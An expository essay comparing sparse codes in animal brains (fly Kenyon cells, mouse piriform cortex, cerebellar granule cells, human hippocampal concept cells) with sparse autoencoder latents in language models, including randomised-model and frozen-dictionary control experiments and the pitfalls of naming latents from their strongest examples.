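In sparse coding models of V1, units become selective because learning matches each dictionary element to a pattern that recurs in images. The olfactory system and the cerebellum also expand a limited set of inputs into a much larger layer of neurons, but the wiring into that layer looks largely random. Neurons in that layer can still be selective, rarely active and useful for learning, so these circuits show how much of a sparse code can arise without learned components. AI researchers have run similar tests by randomising either a language model or the dictionary fitted to it.

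### From fifty channels to two thousand Kenyon cells

The fruit fly *Drosophila* has the best-mapped circuit of this kind. It processes an odour in five steps:

1. Receptor neurons of the same type send their fibres to the same glomerulus, a small cluster of connections. The fly has about 50 glomeruli, so it has about 50 input channels.
2. Projection neurons carry the signals to the mushroom body, the main centre for learning about odours. *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function* counts 126 of them, from 51 glomeruli.
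3. About 2,000 Kenyon cells receive these signals. Each has typically five to seven claw-shaped endings, and each claw contacts one projection neuron's terminal. A Kenyon cell usually fires only when several of its inputs are active together.
4. The Kenyon cells excite the anterior paired lateral neuron (APL), a single large neuron on each side of the brain, which inhibits them in return.
5. A small group of output neurons reads the Kenyon cells. *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection* puts their number at 34 per hemisphere. If a reward or punishment accompanies an odour, dopamine changes the synapses between the active Kenyon cells and these output neurons.

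The early physiological evidence came from locusts, which have about 830 projection neurons and 50,000 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain. In *Oscillations and sparsening of odor representations in the mushroom body*, Perez-Orive, Mazor and colleagues (2002) recorded from 58 projection neurons and 74 Kenyon cells, typically testing 17 odours.

| Measure | Projection neurons | Kenyon cells |
|---|---|---|
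| Typical firing rate without an odour | 3.9 spikes per second | 0.025 spikes per second |
| Share of odours that excite an average cell | 64% | 11% |
| Spikes in the three seconds after an effective odour begins | 19.5 | 2.3 |
| Share of cells that do not respond to an average odour | 33% | 90% |

More than half of the Kenyon cells responded to none of the odours. Electrodes miss silent cells, so the true share of responsive cells may be lower.

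Timing contributes to this selectivity. Locust projection neurons fire in waves, 20 to 30 times a second. Each wave excites the Kenyon cells, and inhibition follows about half a cycle later, so a Kenyon cell has roughly 20 milliseconds to collect enough input to fire. Perez-Orive and colleagues attributed the inhibition to neurons in a neighbouring area, the lateral horn. Later work in locusts found a giant neuron like the fly's APL. According to the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research's *A giant interneuron for sparse coding*, this neuron exchanges signals with all 50,000 Kenyon cells and keeps their activity about equally sparse for weak and strong odours.

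Neurons can fire sparsely even when they are densely wired. Ron Jortner and colleagues estimated in 2007 that each locust Kenyon cell receives input from about half of the projection neurons, so the cells' sparse firing must result mostly from a high threshold and inhibition.

### How random the wiring is

In 2013 Sophie Caron and colleagues traced the inputs of 200 fly Kenyon cells with dye. No two cells received input from the same combination of glomeruli, and the combinations showed no organisation by odour tuning, anatomy or developmental origin. Some glomeruli supplied more inputs than others, but each cell's inputs otherwise seemed random.

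The lack of repeated combinations is weak evidence of random wiring by itself. There are about 100 million ways to choose seven glomeruli from 50, so 200 cells would rarely repeat a combination even if the wiring had considerable structure. The tests for organisation are more informative, but their power depends on the sample size.

Larger samples did reveal structure. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body*, traced connections in electron microscope images of a whole fly brain. They found that certain projection neurons that respond to food odours converge on the same Kenyon cells more often than they would if wiring were random. The fibres of these neurons lie close together, so one Kenyon cell can more easily contact several of them. A computer model of the traced network discriminated inputs from these neurons better than other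 inputs.

*Hybrid neural networks in the mushroom body drive olfactory preference in Drosophila* (Cheng, Charng and colleagues, 2025) analysed a more complete map with 1,745 Kenyon cells. Of 52 glomeruli, 39 connected to some classes of Kenyon cell more often than expected and to others less often. When Cheng and colleagues reduced their sample to the size of Caron's, the same wiring looked random. Their measure needed at least 80 to 100 cells of each class to detect the structure.

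These preferences probably don't come from a fly's own experience of odours. Cheng and colleagues cite a study of mutant flies that lack normal olfactory receptors, in which each class of Kenyon cell still received a similar mix of inputs. So the wiring is best described as random sampling with inherited biases. Those biases may have evolved because some odours matter more to flies, but they match the environment much less closely than they would if each cell were fitted to a recurring pattern.

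The preprint *Restructuring of olfactory representations in the fly brain around odor relationships* reports that the similarities between odour representations in the mushroom body are consistent across flies and differ from those expected in a random network. They correspond better to which odours occur together in natural sources than to how chemically similar the odours are. A learned dictionary might produce this pattern, but so might inherited wiring.

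### An experiment that removes the inhibition

Most studies of sparse coding in brains record activity without changing it. In *Sparse, Decorrelated Odor Coding in the Mushroom Body Enhances Learned Odor Discrimination*, Lin, Bygrave and colleagues (2014) made flies' odour code denser and tested what the flies could still learn. They gave the APL neuron a protein that blocks its output above about 30 °C. At 32 °C, more Kenyon cells responded to most odours, and the responses to different odours became more alike.

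The behavioural test used 694 flies with the same genes. The genetic method switched on the blocking protein by chance in both, one or neither of a fly's two APL neurons, and Lin and colleagues dissected each fly afterwards to find out which. Each fly received electric shocks along with one odour and, five minutes later, chose between that odour and another.

The odour paired with shock was a four-to-one mixture of two fruity chemicals, isoamyl acetate and ethyl butyrate. In the difficult task, the alternative was the same two chemicals in the opposite proportions. In the easy task, it was δ-decalactone, which has little effect on the fly's receptors. At 32 °C, flies with both APL neurons blocked did worse than unblocked flies on the difficult task but equally well on the easy one. At 21 °C, when the protein doesn't interfere with APL, the two groups did equally well on both tasks.

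The recordings explain the difference. Blocking APL increased the overlap between the responses to the two mixtures, but not between the responses to the mixture and to δ-decalactone. If a fly learns by changing the synapses of the active Kenyon cells, overlap causes it to transfer what it learned about one odour to the other. Sparseness helps the fly discriminate between odours only to the extent that it reduces this overlap.

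This is good evidence for the use claim, because the inhibition affected a behaviour that depends on reading the Kenyon cells. It also supports the objective claim better than any of the evidence from V1, because the fly has a dedicated neuron that keeps the code sparse, and losing that neuron's output impairs a useful ability. In V1, Berkes and colleagues expected anaesthesia to disrupt such a mechanism, but found that it made activity sparser.

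The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of sparseness. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that blocking APL could have other effects, and that a definitive test would require activating chosen groups of Kenyon cells directly. Earlier studies had found that learning improved after a weaker intervention, which only reduced APL's production of its inhibitory transmitter. When Lin and colleagues repeated that intervention, it hardly changed the sparseness of the code. They suggest that slightly stronger responses may help a fly retrieve a memory, as long as the responses to different odours remain distinct.

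The term "global inhibition" is also an approximation. *Localized inhibition in the Drosophila mushroom body* reports that activity in one part of APL inhibits nearby Kenyon cells more than distant ones. Different parts of the mushroom body could therefore receive different amounts of inhibition.

### The piriform cortex of mammals

In mammals, the piriform cortex occupies a similar position to the mushroom body. Dan Stettler and Richard Axel imaged it in mice in 2009 and found that each odour activated about 3% to 15% of neurons, which were scattered across the area with no grouping by odour. Individual neurons often responded to several chemically unrelated odours, as expected if each neuron receives a more or less random sample of inputs.

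In the same year, Cindy Poo and Jeffry Isaacson recorded the inputs to single piriform neurons in rats and found that odours caused spikes in only about a tenth of neurons. Excitation was specific to certain odours, whereas inhibition reached most neurons and varied little with the odour. The locust has a similar combination of selective excitation and broad inhibition. In both animals, excitation preceded inhibition in a fast rhythm, leaving only brief periods in which a neuron could fire. Unlike Lin's experiment in flies, neither 2009 study removed the inhibition and measured what an animal could learn.

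The piriform code also changes gradually over time, a phenomenon called representational drift. Carl Schoonover and colleagues (2021) tracked single neurons in mice for weeks. The responses on any one day were good enough to identify the odour, but a linear classifier trained on the first day's responses was close to chance after 32 days. Training the mice to fear an odour didn't stabilise the neurons' response to it. Daily exposure to an odour slowed the drift, which sped up again when the exposure stopped.

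If the areas that receive input from piriform cortex use fixed weights, drift of this size would make them misidentify odours within weeks. Those areas may instead keep adjusting to the changes, or odour identity may depend partly on other areas. In either case, the population can distinguish odours even though individual neurons' responses to them change. SAEs have a related problem, because separate training runs can produce different sets of latents that describe the same activations about equally well. But an SAE's latents stop changing when training ends, so an analyst who keeps using the same SAE does not face drift.

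### Why a random expansion helps a simple learner

An output neuron that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold can make only simple distinctions. Suppose a fly should approach an odour that activates exactly one of two channels and ignore odours that activate both or neither. No pair of weights can do this. If the totals for (1, 0) and (0, 1) both exceed a positive threshold, the total for (1, 1) does too, because it is their sum. Adding a cell that fires only when both channels are active solves the problem. With weights of 1 on each channel and −2 on the added cell, the total is 1 when exactly one channel is active and 0 otherwise.

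A random expansion supplies many such combinations before the animal knows which ones it will need. Learning then has to adjust only the output weights. More cells help only if their responses differ, and Ashok Litwin-Kumar and colleagues (2017) measured this with the dimension of the activity:

dim = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_M)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_M²)

Here M is the number of neurons, and each λ is the variance of the population's responses along one principal component. If three components have equal variance and the rest have none, the dimension is 3. If one component has nearly all the variance, the dimension is close to 1, however many neurons there are.

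When all neurons have the same variance, the formula can be rewritten as

dim = M / [1 + (M − 1)r]

where r is the average squared correlation between pairs of neurons. For 2,000 neurons and an r of 0.01, the dimension is about 95. Doubling the number of neurons raises it only to about 98, and it can never exceed 100. Even weak correlations therefore limit the benefit of expansion.

Litwin-Kumar and colleagues used this measure to study how many inputs each cell should have. If cells have too few inputs, many receive the same combination, and if they have too many, they share so many that their responses become correlated. The dimension was highest when the number of inputs was close to that found in anatomy, about seven for fly Kenyon cells and about four for cerebellar granule cells. When the researchers trained the input connections using feedback, denser wiring became better. The match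 with anatomy is therefore what we would expect if the brain does not learn these connections from feedback.

A random expansion also makes noise worse. Suppose each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, with random weights drawn from a normal distribution, and a threshold leaves either 50% or 5% of units active. The table shows what share of the units active for one stimulus are also active for another.

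| Second stimulus | Cosine similarity of the inputs | Shared units, 50% active | Shared units, 5% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy repeat of the first | 0.95 | 90% | 74% |
| Related stimulus | 0.5 | 67% | 24% |
| Unrelated stimulus | 0 | 50% | 5% |

The sparser code separates different stimuli much better, but it loses more of its active units when the same stimulus returns with noise. Baktash Babadi and Haim Sompolinsky (2014) analysed this trade-off for stimuli that form noisy clusters and proved that random expansion amplifies the noise, more so as the code becomes sparser. Input connections that reflected the clusters reduced both the noise and the unwanted overlap. Random wiring can therefore be good enough for learning without being optimal, and an animal that repeatedly meets the same stimuli could benefit from tuning it.

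### The dispute over cerebellar granule cells

The theory of sparse expansion was first worked out in detail for the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. Its granule cells make up more than half of the neurons in the human brain. Each granule cell typically receives input from about four mossy fibres, and each Purkinje cell, the output neuron, receives input from more than 100,000 granule cells. David Marr (1969) and James Albus (1971) proposed that granule cells turn similar input patterns into sparse patterns with little overlap. A Purkinje cell could then learn a response to one pattern without disturbing its responses to others.

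For decades, no one could record many granule cells at once because the cells are small and densely packed. Imaging eventually gave results that conflicted with the prediction. Andrea Giovannucci and colleagues (2017) followed granule cells in mice learning to blink in response to a signal. By the end of training, about two thirds of the cells responded around the time of the learned blink, and their activity varied together from trial to trial. Laura Knogler and colleagues also reported dense granule cell activity in larval zebrafish that year.

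These results count against a code in which very few granule cells respond to any event. But they don't show that two thirds of the cells fire at the same instant, because calcium signals are slow and blur events that occur close together. Low-dimensional activity is also unsurprising when an animal repeats one simple task, because its neurons have little to distinguish. Frédéric Lanore and colleagues (2021) imaged hundreds of granule cell fibres in spontaneously behaving mice and found high-dimensional activity. Granule cells may therefore separate patterns as Marr and Albus proposed, but with less sparse activity than they expected.

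Marjorie Xie and colleagues (2023) questioned whether we should expect sparse activity. The classical theory assumes that the animal has to assign arbitrary responses to unrelated patterns, and a sparse code is best for that task. But controlling a movement usually requires an output that changes smoothly with the input, so what the animal learns about one arm position should carry over to nearby ones. They showed that the best granule cell code for such tasks is much denser. If this is correct, we can't test the theory by measuring granule cell activity until we know what the circuit is learning to do.

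### Sparse and useful units without recovered components

A Kenyon cell could come to respond to only two of 17 test odours through a nearly random set of inputs, a threshold and inhibition from APL. It would look like a feature detector, and the fly's learning would depend on cells like it, but the combination of inputs that drives it need not correspond to any component of the fly's odour environment. The activity claim and the use claim can therefore both be true of a circuit even when the recovery claim is false.

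A readable latent could likewise be selective because of regularities in the text, or because a large dictionary is bound to have some elements that match a given concept fairly well. Researchers can test these possibilities by randomising different parts of the procedure.

| Control | What is random | What remains trained | What a high score would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random language model | All or most of the model's weights | The SAE | The model's learned computation is unnecessary for the score |
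| Noise in place of tokens | The input vector at every token | The model and the SAE | The score does not depend on the text |
| Frozen decoder | The dictionary elements | The model and the SAE's encoder | Learned directions are unnecessary for the score |
| Frozen encoder | The encoder weights | The model, the dictionary and the activation thresholds | Learned patterns of selectivity are unnecessary for the score |

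### SAEs on random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in each trained matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They also randomised the token embeddings in one version and kept the trained ones in another. They then trained TopK SAEs on each version as usual.

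The scores measured how well a language model could use a written description of a latent to judge whether marked tokens in new text activated that latent. In the largest Pythia model, the average scores for trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. Scores were close to chance when Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but replaced each token's vector with new random noise every time the token appeared. The scores can therefore reveal a lack of structure, but they often don't show whether structure comes from the text or from the model's training.

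We would expect this if a random network preserves much of the structure of its input, as the mushroom body does with odours. A word has the same embedding wherever it occurs, even if that embedding is random, so later layers can still carry a trace of which word it was. An SAE can find this trace and give the word its own latent.

The latents of trained and random models did differ in a way that the scores didn't measure. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, whereas in random models most latents remained specific to one or a few tokens. A description such as "the word *river*" can be accurate and easy to test in either kind of model, so high scores for such latents are poor evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned to compute.

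SAEs on trained models may still find more than token detectors. Each average came from 100 latents, so it could hide a small group of more abstract ones. The gap between trained and random versions was also larger in the smallest models, and Trenton Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference in a one-layer model in 2023.

### Dictionaries with frozen random directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* kept the language model and randomised the SAE. The frozen decoder and frozen encoder are described in the table above. A third version, the soft-frozen decoder, allowed each dictionary element to move during training, but only while its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or higher. These scores are for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

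| SAE | Variance explained | Detecting a concept from one latent | Detecting a concept from five latents | Editing one fact without changing others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.50 on the detection tasks. In the editing test, the researcher transfers latent values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". After a successful edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

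The frozen decoder's score of 0.69 for one latent is the most damaging result for that test, because its dictionary directions were random and it still came within 0.03 of the trained SAE. With 73,728 latents to choose from, almost any concept will correlate with some of them. The frozen encoder is closer to the mushroom body, because its input weights are random and learning adjusts only each latent's threshold and its effect once active. About 30% of its latents still had descriptions that predicted their activity with more than 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

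The paper's summary describes the baselines as matching trained SAEs, but it takes the 0.69 for detecting concepts from the frozen-decoder baseline and the 0.73 for editing from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every test. Across two SAE types (BatchTopK and JumpReLU) and three layers from two language models, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent detection and 20 of 30 for editing. The comparisons used three runs of each SAE.

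The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. An element with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. So a soft-frozen element can learn a lot about a feature without aligning closely with it. This may explain why the soft-frozen SAEs had an average description accuracy of 0.88, close to the 0.90 of trained ones. It also makes the strictly frozen SAEs better controls.

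Neither frozen version removes what the language model has learned, so a random direction in the model's activations can still respond to a concept that the model has made easy to separate. The results show that current tests overstate the dictionary's contribution, but they don't settle whether the model represents the concept.

### Chess

The same kind of control gave a different result in board games. Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2024) fitted SAEs to networks trained to predict moves from written records of chess games, then checked the latents against known facts about the board, such as whether a particular square holds a knight. According to Heap and colleagues, SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from networks with random weights.

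Heap and colleagues suggest that the data explains the difference. In language, a particular concept is usually rare because of what it means, so a method that looks for sparse structure can find it in the text itself. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the same way.

The choice of test probably matters too. A single token can reveal that a text is about rivers, but a knight's position depends on all the moves before it. A network has to track those moves to represent the board, and a random network hasn't learned to do that. If this explanation is right, a random language model should also do badly on properties that depend on a long passage and can't be identified from any single word. The token measurements by Heap and colleagues are consistent with this but don't test it directly.

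*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends training the frozen versions alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap on each test separately. A large gap on a property like the state of a chessboard would be much better evidence of learned features than a high score on a property that can be identified from a single word.

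## Concept cells, grandmother cells and the naming of units

A Kenyon cell in the fly can respond to very few odours without representing anything a person could name. In the human hippocampus, physiologists have recorded neurons whose responses suggest an obvious name, such as that of a famous actress. These recordings revived an old argument about whether single cells represent single things. Much of it concerns how far researchers can generalise from the few stimuli they have time to test. Anyone who names an SAE latent based on the examples that activate it most strongly has a similar problem.

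### Sparse codes and the capacity of a memory

The hippocampus is needed to form new memories of events. David Marr, who had already proposed a theory of sparse expansion in the cerebellum, published a theory of hippocampal memory in 1971. Wixted, Squire and colleagues (2014) note in *Sparse and distributed coding of episodic memory in neurons* that most models since then have assumed that a small share of hippocampal neurons stores each event.

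The main reason is interference. In the usual model, an event activates a set of interconnected neurons and strengthens the synapses between them. If part of the set becomes active again, these synapses activate the rest, so a fragment of the event retrieves the whole. But different events change some of the same synapses.

In a simplified network of 1,000 neurons, all connected to one another, storing a memory switches every connection between the neurons active in that memory from weak to strong. The memories are random and unrelated.

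| | 50% of neurons active | 2% of neurons active |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per memory | 500 | 20 |
| Neurons that two memories share, on average | 250 | 0.4 |
| Connections that one memory makes strong | 25% | 0.04% |
| Strong connections after 100 memories | Nearly 100% | 3.9% |

Suppose half of a stored memory's neurons become active. In the sparse network, each missing neuron has strong connections from all 10 active neurons, while a neuron outside the memory has them from only about 0.4 on average. A threshold can easily separate the two groups. In the dense network, almost every connection is strong, so all the neurons receive the same input and the memory is lost.

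Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls analysed more realistic networks in 1991. Rolls (2013), in *A quantitative theory of the functions of the hippocampal CA3 network*, gives their result for the number of memories that a network can store and retrieve:

p ≈ kC / [a ln(1/a)]

Here C is the number of connections each neuron receives from others in the network, and k is a constant of about 0.2 to 0.3. For neurons that are either on or off, a is the fraction that are active. CA3 is a part of the hippocampus whose neurons are heavily interconnected, with about 12,000 of these connections per neuron in rats. If 2% of its neurons are active for each memory, CA3 can store about 36,000 memories. *Hippocampal Discoveries* (2024) gives a capacity of about 12,000 memories when a is 0.1. It also gives a newer count of 17,500 connections per neuron in humans. Retrieval fails beyond the capacity limit, so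 the network has to overwrite old memories.

Sparser memories also hold less information. An on-or-off neuron can contribute at most 0.47 bits to a memory when 10% of neurons are active, but only 0.14 bits when 2% are. The sparser network stores three times as many memories with less than a third of the information in each, so the total hardly changes.

The formula assumes that memories use unrelated sets of neurons. Rolls proposes that the dentate gyrus, which sends signals to CA3, produces such sets. Its neurons seldom fire, and each CA3 neuron receives only about 46 of their fibres, so each event activates a roughly random set of CA3 neurons. If this is right, the events that activate a given neuron may have nothing in common. The theory therefore gives a good reason for sparse activity in the hippocampus without implying that a person could name what a neuron represents.

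### Neurons that respond to one person

Some epilepsy patients have electrodes in their brains for a week or more while doctors locate the source of their seizures. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight such patients with electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus and several neighbouring areas.

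Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of people, buildings, animals and objects. For each picture that produced a response, the researchers showed three to eight different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object in a later session. They counted a response only if it contained at least two spikes and exceeded the average background by five standard deviations.

Of 993 recorded units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and these responded to 2.8% of the pictures on average. Fifty-one of the 132 units responded consistently to different pictures of the same subject. A unit here is either a single neuron or a few neurons whose spikes the software could not separate, and 30 of the 51 were single neurons.

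One hippocampal neuron fired for all seven pictures showing the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, and was almost silent for most other pictures. A neuron in another patient fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in a Catwoman costume and her written name, but not for other women dressed as Catwoman. A third unit fired for both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, so the unit seemed to respond to what the patient thought the building was. Only eight of the 132 responsive units fired selectively for both pictures of a subject and its written name.

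Quian Quiroga, in *Gnostic cells in the 21st century*, calls such neurons concept cells. But the 2005 paper did not conclude that each person has a dedicated neuron. Some units responded to two different people, and half an hour of pictures covers very little of what a patient knows. Quian Quiroga and colleagues also reasoned that if each neuron responded to only one thing, they would have been very unlikely to find a picture of that thing so quickly.

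### How many things one neuron responds to

A calculation illustrates the last argument. Suppose that a patient recognises 20,000 things and that each neuron responds to exactly one. A session with 88 randomly chosen pictures would have a 0.44% chance of including a given neuron's preferred subject. Recording 42 units per session, the researchers would expect to find one responsive unit about every five sessions. They found about eight per session. Choosing familiar subjects improves the odds, but probably not by a factor of 40.

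Suppose a neuron responds to 100 of the 20,000 things, or 0.5%. If it responds to one picture, the chance that it responds to none of the other 87 is 0.995⁸⁷, or about 65%, so most such neurons would appear to represent a single thing.

In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) used this kind of reasoning to estimate the share of things that a neuron responds to. They treated every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely at first, then used Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each share was, given how many pictures had produced a response in each session. Their data came from 1,425 units in 34 sessions. The average estimate was 0.54% with the threshold of five standard deviations and 1.2% with a threshold of three.

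If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, a share of 0.54% means each neuron responds to about 50 to 150 of them. The medial temporal lobes have about a billion neurons, so each thing would activate about five million neurons. A code can therefore be very sparse and still be far from having one neuron for each thing.

The calculation assumes that all neurons are equally selective. If the share is 0.54%, a typical session should have 15.9 units that respond to at least one picture and 17.9 pictures that produce a response. The actual averages were 7.9 units and 16.4 pictures. The number of pictures was close to the prediction, but only about half as many units responded as expected. Neurons therefore probably differ in selectivity, with some responding to almost nothing and others to more than 150 things.

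Waydo and colleagues consider their estimate an upper bound, because electrodes miss silent neurons and the patients saw mostly familiar subjects. If half of the unresponsive units have some unrelated function, however, the estimate rises from 0.54% to 0.9%. The neurons might also signal that something is familiar or recent, rather than what it is. Each neuron might then respond to only one or a few of perhaps several hundred things the patient is currently keeping track of.

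### Memories of single events

Knowing who Jennifer Aniston is differs from remembering that her picture appeared ten minutes ago. Theories of hippocampal capacity are mainly about the second kind, called episodic memory. Wixted and colleagues tested it in nine patients, who studied lists of 32 words and then tried to recognise them among 32 new ones. Each test word appeared only once.

The researchers compared a local code with two alternatives. In a fully distributed code, nearly every neuron changes its firing slightly for every remembered word, while in a sparse distributed code, a few neurons change their firing substantially for each word. Averages can't distinguish these two, because a mean increase of 0.1 could come from an increase of 0.1 for every word or an increase of 2 for one word in 20.

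Wixted and colleagues therefore compared the full distributions of spike counts for old and new words across 220 hippocampal units. The distributions were almost the same except at the top, where strong responses were more common for old words. These strong responses occurred in 1.6% of all pairings of an old word with a unit, and in 2.8% when only single neurons were counted. The 30 strongest single-neuron responses came from 22 of the 34 neurons and involved 20 different words, so they were not confined to a small group of neurons.

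These percentages probably overstate the share of true memory responses, since some new words also produced high spike counts by chance. The increases were also small, from an average of 2.3 spikes before the word to 4.1 after it. Because each word appeared only once in the test, the researchers couldn't check whether a neuron responded reliably to a particular word.

Tallman, Steinmetz and Wixted (2025), in *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus*, repeated the analysis on another group's recordings from 736 hippocampal neurons, this time from patients who had to recognise pictures. Strong responses again seemed more common for old items, but the difference within the hippocampus was not significant (p = 0.07). It was significant for the pictures that patients remembered (p = 0.036) and absent for those they forgot. This links the sparse responses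 to behaviour, but only by correlation.

Some researchers think that human memories reuse concept cells, so that every memory involving the same person shares some neurons. Tallman and colleagues present their results as a rebuttal of this view, but acknowledge that they can't rule out some overlap. Shared neurons would increase interference between memories, but could also help people connect events.

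### The grandmother cell dispute

The term "grandmother cell" began as a joke. In 1969, the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students about a fictional surgeon who cut out the cells that represented a patient's mother and, encouraged by his success, moved on to grandmother cells (Barwich, 2019, *The Value of Failure in Science*). A few years earlier, the Polish physiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed similar cells, which he called gnostic units.

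Barwich argues that the term "grandmother cell" never had an exact meaning. It was unclear whether such a cell would respond to any grandmother or only one's own, and whether it would respond to her voice as well as her face. This vagueness made the idea hard to test.

In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers defended a version of the grandmother cell idea based on localist models of word recognition. In these models, each unit represents one word but is also weakly active for similar ones, so the unit for "dog" may respond a little to "log". Several units may represent the same word. On this definition, a neuron can respond to more than one thing and still represent only one. Bowers argued that highly selective neurons fit these models better than they fit distributed models, in which single units have no meaning of their own.

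David Plaut and James McClelland replied in 2010 that the same recordings fit a distributed code, in which each thing activates many neurons and each neuron helps to represent many things. Labelling a neuron by its best stimulus ignores its weaker responses, which they considered part of the code because overlap between the neurons activated by similar things lets a network apply what it has learned about one to the others.

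Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and Gabriel Kreiman objected to Bowers's use of the evidence because a neuron that responds to one of a hundred pictures may also respond to many things that the patient wasn't shown. The calculation above supports them, since even a neuron that responds to 100 things will often seem to respond to only one. Waydo's estimate is an average, so it doesn't rule out a few neurons that represent a single thing, but short sessions can't identify them.

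The recordings are strong evidence against a strict version of the hypothesis, in which neurons and the things they represent correspond one to one. They can't settle the disagreement between Bowers and his critics about weaker responses, which depends on whether the neurons that receive these signals use the weaker responses.

Bowers, Ivan Vankov and colleagues later asked why a network would learn selective units at all. In a 2014 paper they pointed to the problem of keeping several things in mind at once. Suppose that four units represent four words:

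| Word | Active units |
|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 |
| B | 3 and 4 |
| C | 1 and 3 |
| D | 2 and 4 |

Each word has a distinct pattern, but A and B together activate all four units, and so do C and D. The combined pattern therefore doesn't show which pair is present. Bowers and colleagues call this the superposition catastrophe. Research on language models uses "superposition" in a different sense.

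Among recurrent networks trained to hold words in short-term memory, those that had to hold several at once developed units selective for single letters or words, and the number of such units grew with the number of words. The training did not penalise activity, so this is another way selective units can arise without a sparseness objective.

However, a sparse distributed code can also represent several things at once with little ambiguity, without a unit for each word. In the earlier network of 1,000 neurons, where each memory activates 20, two memories together activate about 40, and an unrelated memory would very rarely lie entirely within those 40.

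### Recordings during speech

Recording neurons during a story samples a much wider range of meanings than recording during a picture session, because a story contains far more words than the session contains pictures. *The neural code for semantics during language comprehension*, the abstract of a talk at Oxford, describes recordings from hundreds of hippocampal neurons while people listened to stories. The team proposed that the brain represents a word's meaning by a pattern of activity across many units, as language models do.

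According to an abstract of this work that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, single neurons responded to words from several unrelated categories. The abstract also reports that words closer in meaning tended to produce more similar responses across the population. The researchers call this a vector-like code, in which the pattern across neurons represents a word's meaning.

Related preprints extend these findings. *Mirror manifolds* (2025) reports that hippocampal neurons encode the meanings of words patients speak as well as words they hear in conversation. *Attention is all you need (in the brain)* (2025) reports that neurons also encode a word's position. Katlowitz (2025) found information about meaning and grammar in the hippocampus of anaesthetised patients, so at least some of this activity doesn't depend on conscious recognition.

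Recordings from cortex show a similar mixture of selective and distributed responses. In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* (2024), neurons in prefrontal cortex responded selectively to word meanings, but their responses depended on the sentence. *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches* (2026) describes neurons that carry information about speech sounds, syllables and words at once, although some are tuned to particular ones. In *Top-down semantic predictions align phonetic neuronal dynamics in human superior temporal gyrus* (2026), local populations in three patients had distributed representations of both speech sounds and meanings.

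These results conflict with concept cells less than they seem to. If a neuron responds to 100 of 20,000 things, those things could easily come from unrelated categories. A code can also be both vector-like and sparse, because a list of firing rates is a vector even if most of them are zero. The 2005 study counted only very strong responses, which makes activity look sparser, as it does in V1. An analysis of population patterns can also use small changes in firing rate.

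Concept-like responses also occur during language comprehension. Dijksterhuis, Self and colleagues recorded hippocampal neurons while patients read sentences (*Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons*). Neurons selective for a particular noun became active again when a pronoun referred back to it. A neuron can therefore respond to a concept even where the text doesn't name it.

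The recordings are harder to reconcile with the theory of memory capacity. If similar meanings have similar patterns, those patterns share more neurons than the random patterns in Treves and Rolls's formula. The recordings and the theory could both be right if one part of the hippocampus uses overlapping codes for meaning and another uses separate codes for events. But the human studies of episodic memory did not identify which part of the hippocampus each neuron was in, so they can't test this explanation.

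### Naming latents from their strongest examples

Analysts often name an SAE latent by reading the 10 or 20 passages that activate it most. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2021 that this can be misleading. They asked annotators to look for patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons or random directions in BERT, an early language model. The annotators found patterns for random directions about as often as for neurons. The apparent meaning of a neuron or direction could also change when the sentences came from a different collection of text.

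One reason is that related sentences tend to have similar activation vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to resemble one another, even if the model doesn't represent their common subject along that direction.

Strong examples also show only part of what a latent does. Precision is the share of a latent's activations on which the named thing is present. Recall is the share of the thing's occurrences on which the latent is active. Suppose that 1,000 of a million tokens are about chess, and an analyst names a latent "chess" after reading its 20 strongest examples:

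| Activations counted | Active tokens | Active tokens about chess | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest 20 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2% |
| Strongest 200 | 200 | 150 | 75% | 15% |
| All | 2,000 | 500 | 25% | 50% |

The name fits every example the analyst read, but it is wrong for three quarters of the latent's activity, and the latent is inactive on half of the text about chess. Absorption is one cause of such poor recall.

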